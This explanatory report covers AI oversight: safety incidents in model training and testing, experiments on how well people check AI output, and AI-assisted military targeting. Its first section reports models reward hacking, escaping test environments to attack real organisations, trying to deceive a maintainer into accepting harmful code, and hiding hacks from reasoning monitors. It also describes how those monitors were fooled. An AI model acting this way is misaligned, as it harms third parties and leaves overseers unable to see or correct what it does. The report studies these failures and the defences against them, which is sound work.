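To test how flawed training environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a high score. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Because the exposure to flawed environments was extreme, the experiment cannot establish that they caused any particular failure in a real model, but it does give a reason to take a backlog of unvetted training tasks seriously.

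### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. People and monitoring software read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. This monitoring is useful only as long as the model has no incentive to leave things out.

In a small training run, Google accidentally gave a model an incentive to leave reward hacking out of its written reasoning, because a penalty for the hacking also acted on that reasoning. Google disclosed the mistake in its October 2026 safety report, published alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which introduced the company's approach to Gemini 4 Argon's safety and security. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent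 in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Training strengthens whatever behavior comes before a high score. If a model loses points when its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can recover them by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Leaving out the mention is often easier, and the model keeps any points the shortcut earns. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning to deceive anyone.

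Someone who monitored the run only by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. Because Google also examined the solutions, it could tell that the model was not. A person who later monitors such a model in operation may have only its reasoning to go on, and nothing in that reasoning would reveal that training had distorted it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the overseer keeps their causal power but loses epistemic access because of a mistake the developers made months earlier.

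The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the 26% figure is based on indirect signs of hacking. But in a comparable Google run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore probably why the model in the first run stopped mentioning it.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. It found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that observers might miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly think it unintentional because the reasoning looks innocent. Developers might also use such a model to teach its successor how to reason, and so pass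 the distortion on. Redwood Research grants that Anthropic's safety arguments do not rely much on readable reasoning, which makes the accidents less damaging to them.

Deliberate design choices can have the same effect. The Information, a news outlet, reported that OpenAI was using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful guide to how it reached its answer. The post *anthropic has some alignment problems*, which relays the report, adds that nobody had yet observed this problem in practice.

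### Tests that reached real systems

Laboratories test models for dangerous abilities before release, and some of these tests involve breaking into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to retrieve a piece of information hidden on another machine. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour so that they can measure the model's full capabilities. The safety of the exercise then depends largely on how well the test environment is isolated from other systems.

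On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

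In the most serious break-in, measured by data taken, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.

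The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had opened the internet connection on purpose so that models could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. It had assumed they would not use the connection against real people. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had also never told the models what they must not do online, because that had not seemed necessary.

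AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Human approval at the last step worked here. The maintainer could reject the change, knew enough to see what was wrong with it, and had no reason to want it accepted. But AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several cases as narrow, because it depended on people's vigilance. The maintainer also had no part in the test and had never agreed to be its safeguard.

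### How the testers found out

The unauthorised actions in AISI's exercise began on 25 July. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. AISI detected the transfer through general network monitoring because it had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran.

Anthropic took months to detect the earliest of its three incidents, which dated from April. It began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic started to review 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified the three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

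The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August among runs that its search had overlooked, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

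People could not have done this by reading. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Apollo researcher Bronson Schoen mentions a single attempt at an AISI test in which the model's reasoning ran to roughly 100 million tokens, or word fragments. One person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 5,000 hours to get through it. The staff responsible for these models therefore rely largely on other models to find out what they did, and their control depends on how well that search works.

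Reading the models' reasoning did not settle what had happened either. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because the models had written that their environment was simulated. By September, it had conceded that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own words. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

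In the most reassuring part of the July account, Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself. This evidence also became weaker when researchers reran the exercise from various points. The model usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Several details make it unlikely that the incidents were a publicity stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were, a possibility some commentators raised, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service. AISI has no model to sell. GitHub, the platform where the worst of AISI's incidents took place, confirmed that the activity had broken its rules. Anthropic's second account was also less flattering than its first.

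### What the testers changed

Both organisations moved control earlier in the process. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that monitors tests in real time and sorts actions into permitted and suspicious. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Under the definitions in Manheim and Homewood, this is control, whereas the old practice of reviewing a sample of records afterwards was oversight.

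Anthropic also asked outside testers to commit to new practices. Testers should run tests without internet access by default and verify before every evaluation that there is none. They should confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot finish a task as intended is more likely to look for a way around it. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" can be false, as it was in July.

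AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitors that can block an action while a test is running. Testers will have to justify internet access each time. AISI will also check that tasks are solvable, because errors in some of its instructions had made the exercise look impossible to complete within the permitted limits.

How well the new defences would have worked depends on what information they use. Anthropic replayed the incidents and found that its live monitors caught them reliably. The monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, too, accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The same information had misled Anthropic's staff in July, so having monitors review it as well added little protection.

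In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The later models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how far the result applies to real systems. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed the problem because it had never included an exercise with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real and no permitted solution. METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to records and staff.

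### Whether European law covers such tests

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the laboratories' tests. A practical argument for the exemption is that testers need freedom to discover what a model can do before its public release, and they might run fewer tests if each one carried a legal risk.

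The exemption's wording also supports the opposing view, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a model enters a real company's database during a test, the test looks like a real-world one to that company, whatever the tester intended. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests a planned trial, and Anthropic had planned a simulation that it failed to isolate. Under that reading, a tester who deliberately opens a connection could face stricter rules than one who leaves it open by mistake, which would be odd for a safety law. The exemption is also a weaker defence for tests on a model that customers already use, because it ends once the model is on the market.

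By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

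## Experiments on people who check AI output

To count the errors that reviewers miss, researchers need to know in advance which outputs are wrong, so they run experiments in which they control when the AI makes a mistake. People who act as the last check in these experiments miss many errors, and a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

### Doctors with a failing AI

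*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether physicians would notice an AI system breaking down. With the system's help, 48 physicians each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers set the system's recommendations so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96%, a figure based on published results for a real system.

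Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing. It is meant to get people to think about a case first, so that they treat the AI's recommendation as a second opinion.

When the AI was 90% accurate, participants' final answers were right 81% of the time, so the AI alone would have done better. In the second and third blocks, participants scored above the AI's 60% and 50% but below the judge-first group's unaided answers. They scored 58% in the last block. The judge-first group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so the recordings had probably not become harder. Participants would have done better in the later blocks by ignoring the AI.

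Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the number rose to 18.

Judging first did not help either. In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% right and the other group 65%, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is evidence against a large benefit. Some participants must have had the right answer and given it up. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell during the experiment, although the accuracy of those answers did not, and this confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves.

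The trial was small and artificial. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and only about one participant in nine worked in cardiology. The AI failed quickly and always in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they cannot be certain what caused the result there. But the judge-first group saw the same mismatched pictures when giving its unaided answers, and the accuracy of those answers held up, which suggests that the recommendations were the cause. Doctors in a real clinic would have more information about the patient but less time, and the AI's fault would probably be harder to spot.

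Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they should do at least as well as the person alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI worked well and the second when it worked badly. A hospital that records only whether a doctor confirmed each result could not tell whether it meets either standard.

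### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias can be very strong even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated and far less accurate than any product a hospital would knowingly buy, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice.

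Part of the explanation is anchoring, the tendency of an initial answer to pull later judgments towards it. A radiologist who has just read a suggested category may look for signs that support it and stop looking once they find some. But anchoring cannot fully explain the heart-sound results, because the judge-first group formed its opinion before the AI gave one. Deference to a source that seems more competent would explain both results.

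Doctors can also fail to follow correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve in a selected group of patients. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases, and their reporting changed little with the AI's help, particularly among the most experienced. Experience may therefore protect people against bad advice partly by making them less responsive to advice in general. Reviewers add something only if they can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

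### Explanations can persuade without informing

AI output should be easier to check when the AI gives its reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this idea in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). They asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts and 156 community volunteers according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, to screen 48 entries in a global health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some received a pass-or-fail recommendation on each entry from the language model GPT-4, and some received the same recommendation with a written rationale.

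In a study of 3,002 decisions by Lane and colleagues, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely than those without it to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an entry. Evaluators who also saw the AI's written rationales were more compliant than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better. The researchers attribute the compliance to how persuasive and coherent the rationales were, but a language model can also write a coherent rationale for a bad recommendation.

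The two versions of the study differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI. In 2025 the researchers reported that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. In the later version, which Wright (2026) covers in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. The explanations led evaluators to reject substantially more entries that an expert panel would have let through. In both versions, the explanations increased compliance without improving decisions. However, the researchers judged decisions by the panel's opinion, and nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded.

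Evidence from other experiments is less clear. Ruth Cohen and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained itself in fluent prose and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the differences between the forms of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers revised their paper to conclude that no single form works everywhere. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which most general users found narrative explanations more convincing than technical ones. The narratives also improved users' understanding of the model but did not affect how often they agreed with it.

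### People and AI compared with either alone

The best-known meta-analysis of such experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, almost all before current language models were in wide use. It compares groups using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

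Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure has a margin of error from −0.52 to −0.18, so the shortfall may not have grown since 2024.

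Only 171 of the 1,955 results address that shortfall, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. A company that leaves out this test could easily conclude that its reviewers and its AI work well together when the AI would do better alone. The results also vary a great deal between experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Perhaps more importantly for oversight, the analysis concerns average performance. An organisation may reasonably accept a slightly worse average if its reviewers prevent the few errors that would do the most damage.

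Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, which seems to contradict the Harvard experiment. But the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

Feedback might explain some of the conflict. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the original meta-analysis. When participants received explanations and learned whether their decisions had been right, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. When they received explanations without feedback, the pair tended to do worse. This is plausible because people can hardly learn which explanations to distrust without finding out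 which were wrong. However, the result comes from comparing different studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

### When an agent asks permission for every step

In most of these experiments, people judge a few dozen cases. Users of coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a person's computer, may face hundreds of decisions a day because many agents ask for approval before each step. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), users have to keep track of the agent's plan and foresee the effects of each command while trying to get their own work done. The result is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

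Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. To test whether users catch dangerous commands, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

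The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Declining vigilance would explain this, because people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Workload may have contributed too, since each prompt interrupts a task the user wants to finish. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

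Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people might take more care with their own files. However, Anthropic reports that 62% of real users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In earlier usage data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, as The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

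The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently do read plans and object to some of them. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and describes something the user cares about. Requests to run single commands lack these advantages and can arrive dozens of times a day.

An agent can also shape decisions that the person believes to be their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the favoured option 86% of the time. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's,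 and when they explained their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the specialists may not have made any mistakes. But a random choice determined most of their analysis, and they seem not to have noticed. This is much closer to an illusion of control than the drone experiment was. Anyone who read their explanations would probably conclude that an expert had weighed the alternatives independently.

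Mitchell and colleagues warn that such approvals may also distort future models. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, a model may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve with little scrutiny. The researchers have not measured this effect.

### What a reviewer's time can achieve

Suppose a system makes 2,000 recommendations a day and 5% of them are wrong. Four reviewers work seven hours each, which gives them about 50 seconds per recommendation. If they catch 40% of the 100 errors, 60 remain. If the developer instead cuts the error rate to 2% before release, 40 errors remain without any review.

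The example assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that reviewers spend every minute reviewing, and that they never overturn a correct recommendation. The 40% figure is also an assumption. At the rate Anthropic measured for dangerous commands, 86 errors would remain.

The assumption about wrong overrides matters most. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors and overturn a share *f* of the correct recommendations, then for *N* recommendations with an error rate *e*:

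errors left = *N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

| Error rate before review | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No review | None | 100 |
| 5% | 40% | None | 60 |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 79 |
| 2% | No review | None | 40 |
| 2% | 40% | None | 24 |
| 2% | 40% | 1% | 44 |

With the better system, reviewers who wrongly overturn just 1% of correct recommendations do slightly more harm than good, because they have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to overturn. This may have happened in the first block of the heart-sound trial, where participants scored below an AI that was right nine times out of ten.

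Review leaves fewer errors than the improved system if reviewers catch more than 60% of the errors and rarely overturn anything correct. The same is true if the developer can only reduce the error rate to 4%, which would leave 80 errors, compared with 60 under review. Review may also be the better choice when errors differ in severity. If ten of the 100 errors would ruin someone's life and reviewers reliably catch those ten, the 30 ordinary errors they also catch hardly matter. Reviewers may be the only protection against a fault that appears after release, though the heart-sound trial gives little reason to expect them to notice it. An organisation can also improve the system and still have people review its output.

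### Remedies and how well they work

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support reviewers, including breaks, rotation between tasks, planted errors and having people record their own opinion first. They took most of the list from earlier research and did not test it on people who oversee agents. The evidence is stronger for some of these methods than for others.

Making people think before they see the AI's answer has the most mixed record. It failed in the heart-sound trial. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in earlier experiments at Harvard, people already inclined to think hard benefited most. In routine work, users typically abandon tools that require the extra effort. An employer could require it, and regular unaided judgments might also help preserve skills, but these judgments take time that reviewers may not have.

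Planted errors are useful mainly for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes. In the example above, the deployer could insert 20 known errors a day, which would take about 17 minutes of combined reviewing time. After 20 working days it would know the catch rate to within about five percentage points, provided the planted errors resembled real ones. None of these experiments establishes that planting errors makes people more alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break or retraining, but warn that recording them amounts to workplace surveillance and that managers may use the records to judge staff.

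Smaller caseloads should help, since testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. But even early in a session, they let about five out of six through, so shorter sessions alone would leave most of the problem. Having people review only the riskiest items may help more. If reviewers in the example checked only the 500 riskiest recommendations, they would have more than three minutes for each. This works only if something can reliably identify the risky ones, and that selection can go badly wrong, as it did at the Dutch benefits office.

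Reviewers also need information that the AI did not supply. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) describes MIT research showing that people often mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. A doctor who agrees with the AI after looking at the same scan adds less than it seems, but can add more if they know the patient's history. Extra information is not enough on its own, though. In the heart-sound trial, most participants failed to report a decline even though the mismatched pictures were a clear sign of trouble.

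Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting malfunctions. One doctor sees too few cases to distinguish a failing system from a run of difficult patients. A hospital can follow thousands of results and notice when, for example, the share of abnormal heart sounds suddenly doubles. It can then switch the system off for everyone, which a doctor who overrides one recommendation at a time cannot do.

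## AI-assisted military targeting: approval at the last step

Armed forces use AI to find and rank possible targets, and governments usually defend the practice by pointing out that a person approves every attack. That person acts near the end of a long process, after others have decided what to record about a place in the intelligence files, which files the software uses, and how many targets the staff must handle in a day.

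### From data to strike

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by teaching software to recognise objects in drone footage. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the system merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also picked the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested a direction of attack and a munition.

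Suppose the target is a building. It starts as an entry in an intelligence database, where an analyst has recorded what the building is and who uses it. Software combines the entry with newer data and nominates the building, usually as one item on a long list. A target analyst checks the nomination, and specialists may estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. A commander then takes legal advice and approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves it, a crew carries it out.

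| Step | Who can change the outcome | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Analysts who keep the intelligence records | Correct an entry or mark it as out of date |
| Nomination | Designers and the staff who configure the software | Choose the data sources, set thresholds, build in warnings |
| Check | Target analysts and civilian-harm specialists | Ask for fresh images, object to a target |
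| Approval | The commander and those who set the pace of the campaign | Refuse, postpone, restrict the attack, allow more time |
| Attack | The crew or operator | Abort, if they can see the target and there is still time |

The commander can refuse any target but usually has only the information passed on from earlier steps. The crew's ability to stop a strike depends on the weapon. A drone pilot watching the building may see children and break off, whereas sailors launching a cruise missile from a distant ship work from coordinates others gave them.

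Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of very quick approval concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select people in Gaza for bombing. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quote him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer complained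 that 36,000 more targets were always waiting, a number that one person could approve in 200 hours at 20 seconds each.

According to Abraham, officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. This check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The officers also told him that the army allowed staff to rely on Lavender after examining a sample of its selections and finding about 10% of them wrong. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender had marked about 3,700 of them wrongly.

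The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently.

The military's reply contradicts the officers on what the software did. Their accounts of the checks could both be true, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing their work. The officers were anonymous and outsiders could not inspect the system, so the report does not establish how typical the 20-second check was. If the officers were right, the review was a token one, and they could not have fixed it by trying harder. Whoever accepted a one-in-ten error rate and set the workload had more control over who was bombed than the officer who approved each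 name.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, recorded 95 people wounded and at least 157 killed. Other counts of the dead are higher, including 182 reported by Iranian state media.

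The US government had not published its findings by late October. Until June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Investigators submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Senior officials later planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the inquiry therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

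The evidence is strongest for old data as a cause, because anyone can check part of it. The school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall appeared between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed a soccer pitch and playground markings, and the school later had its own website. American records still listed the site as a military facility. Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* relays from the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the site a target and passed the information to Central Command.

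An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The analyst had no effective way to change the target list, and the information did not reach the people who could.

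The military may also have ignored more general warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that it had done so repeatedly for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development platform had built-in alerts, and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Under orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The US campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people prepared those strikes in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but one specialist could have examined only a small fraction of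 the targets.

### What AI contributed in Minab

Early reports played down the role of AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the mistake, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

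Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Staff used the system to complete work on target lists in minutes that had taken hours in earlier wars, and some at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school.

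The March and September reports are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then turned the record into a recommendation, and some of the staff who saw the recommendation assumed the software had already checked the data. This resembles automation bias, although nobody outside the inquiry knows what the individual reviewers were thinking. It is also unclear how the alerts in CNN's report relate to the warning that staff expected from Maven. The platform may have flagged old records by date without comparing them with new images. If so, staff could have dismissed those alerts and still expected Maven to warn them when new images contradicted a record.

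The role of Anthropic's Claude is less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes that Claude suggested the school. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's restrictions on military use.

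Nothing in these reports suggests that software launched the attack by itself. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was not a finding of the inquiry. If he is right, human approval did not protect the school because it relied on the same false record as the recommendation.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The update is not an admission of fault, since companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause, but it shows that the designers could have built in such a check. An analysis in Lawfare puts more weight on the US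 military, arguing that it already has the tools to reduce civilian harm and needs the commitment to use them. Both the check and the commitment would have helped, because a new warning does little if staff ignore warnings to save time.

### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

One bad strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate in general. To look for a broader pattern, Shabibi (2026) compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after US forces introduced an early version of Maven there in December 2017. Airwars, which published the study, *Maven's dawn*, with The Intercept, had long tracked these strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

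| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. One of Maven's goals was to find more targets and strike them faster, so the software may have contributed to the increase in strikes.

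But other changes at the same time could each have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

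The forces in Somalia may also have made little use of Maven. Special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, according to a history of the project in Lawfare. If they left it disconnected for long, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the new rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not separate AI-assisted strikes from the rest. The study therefore gives no good evidence that Maven caused more deaths, but it does count against the claim that the software made strikes safer, for which Shabibi found no evidence.

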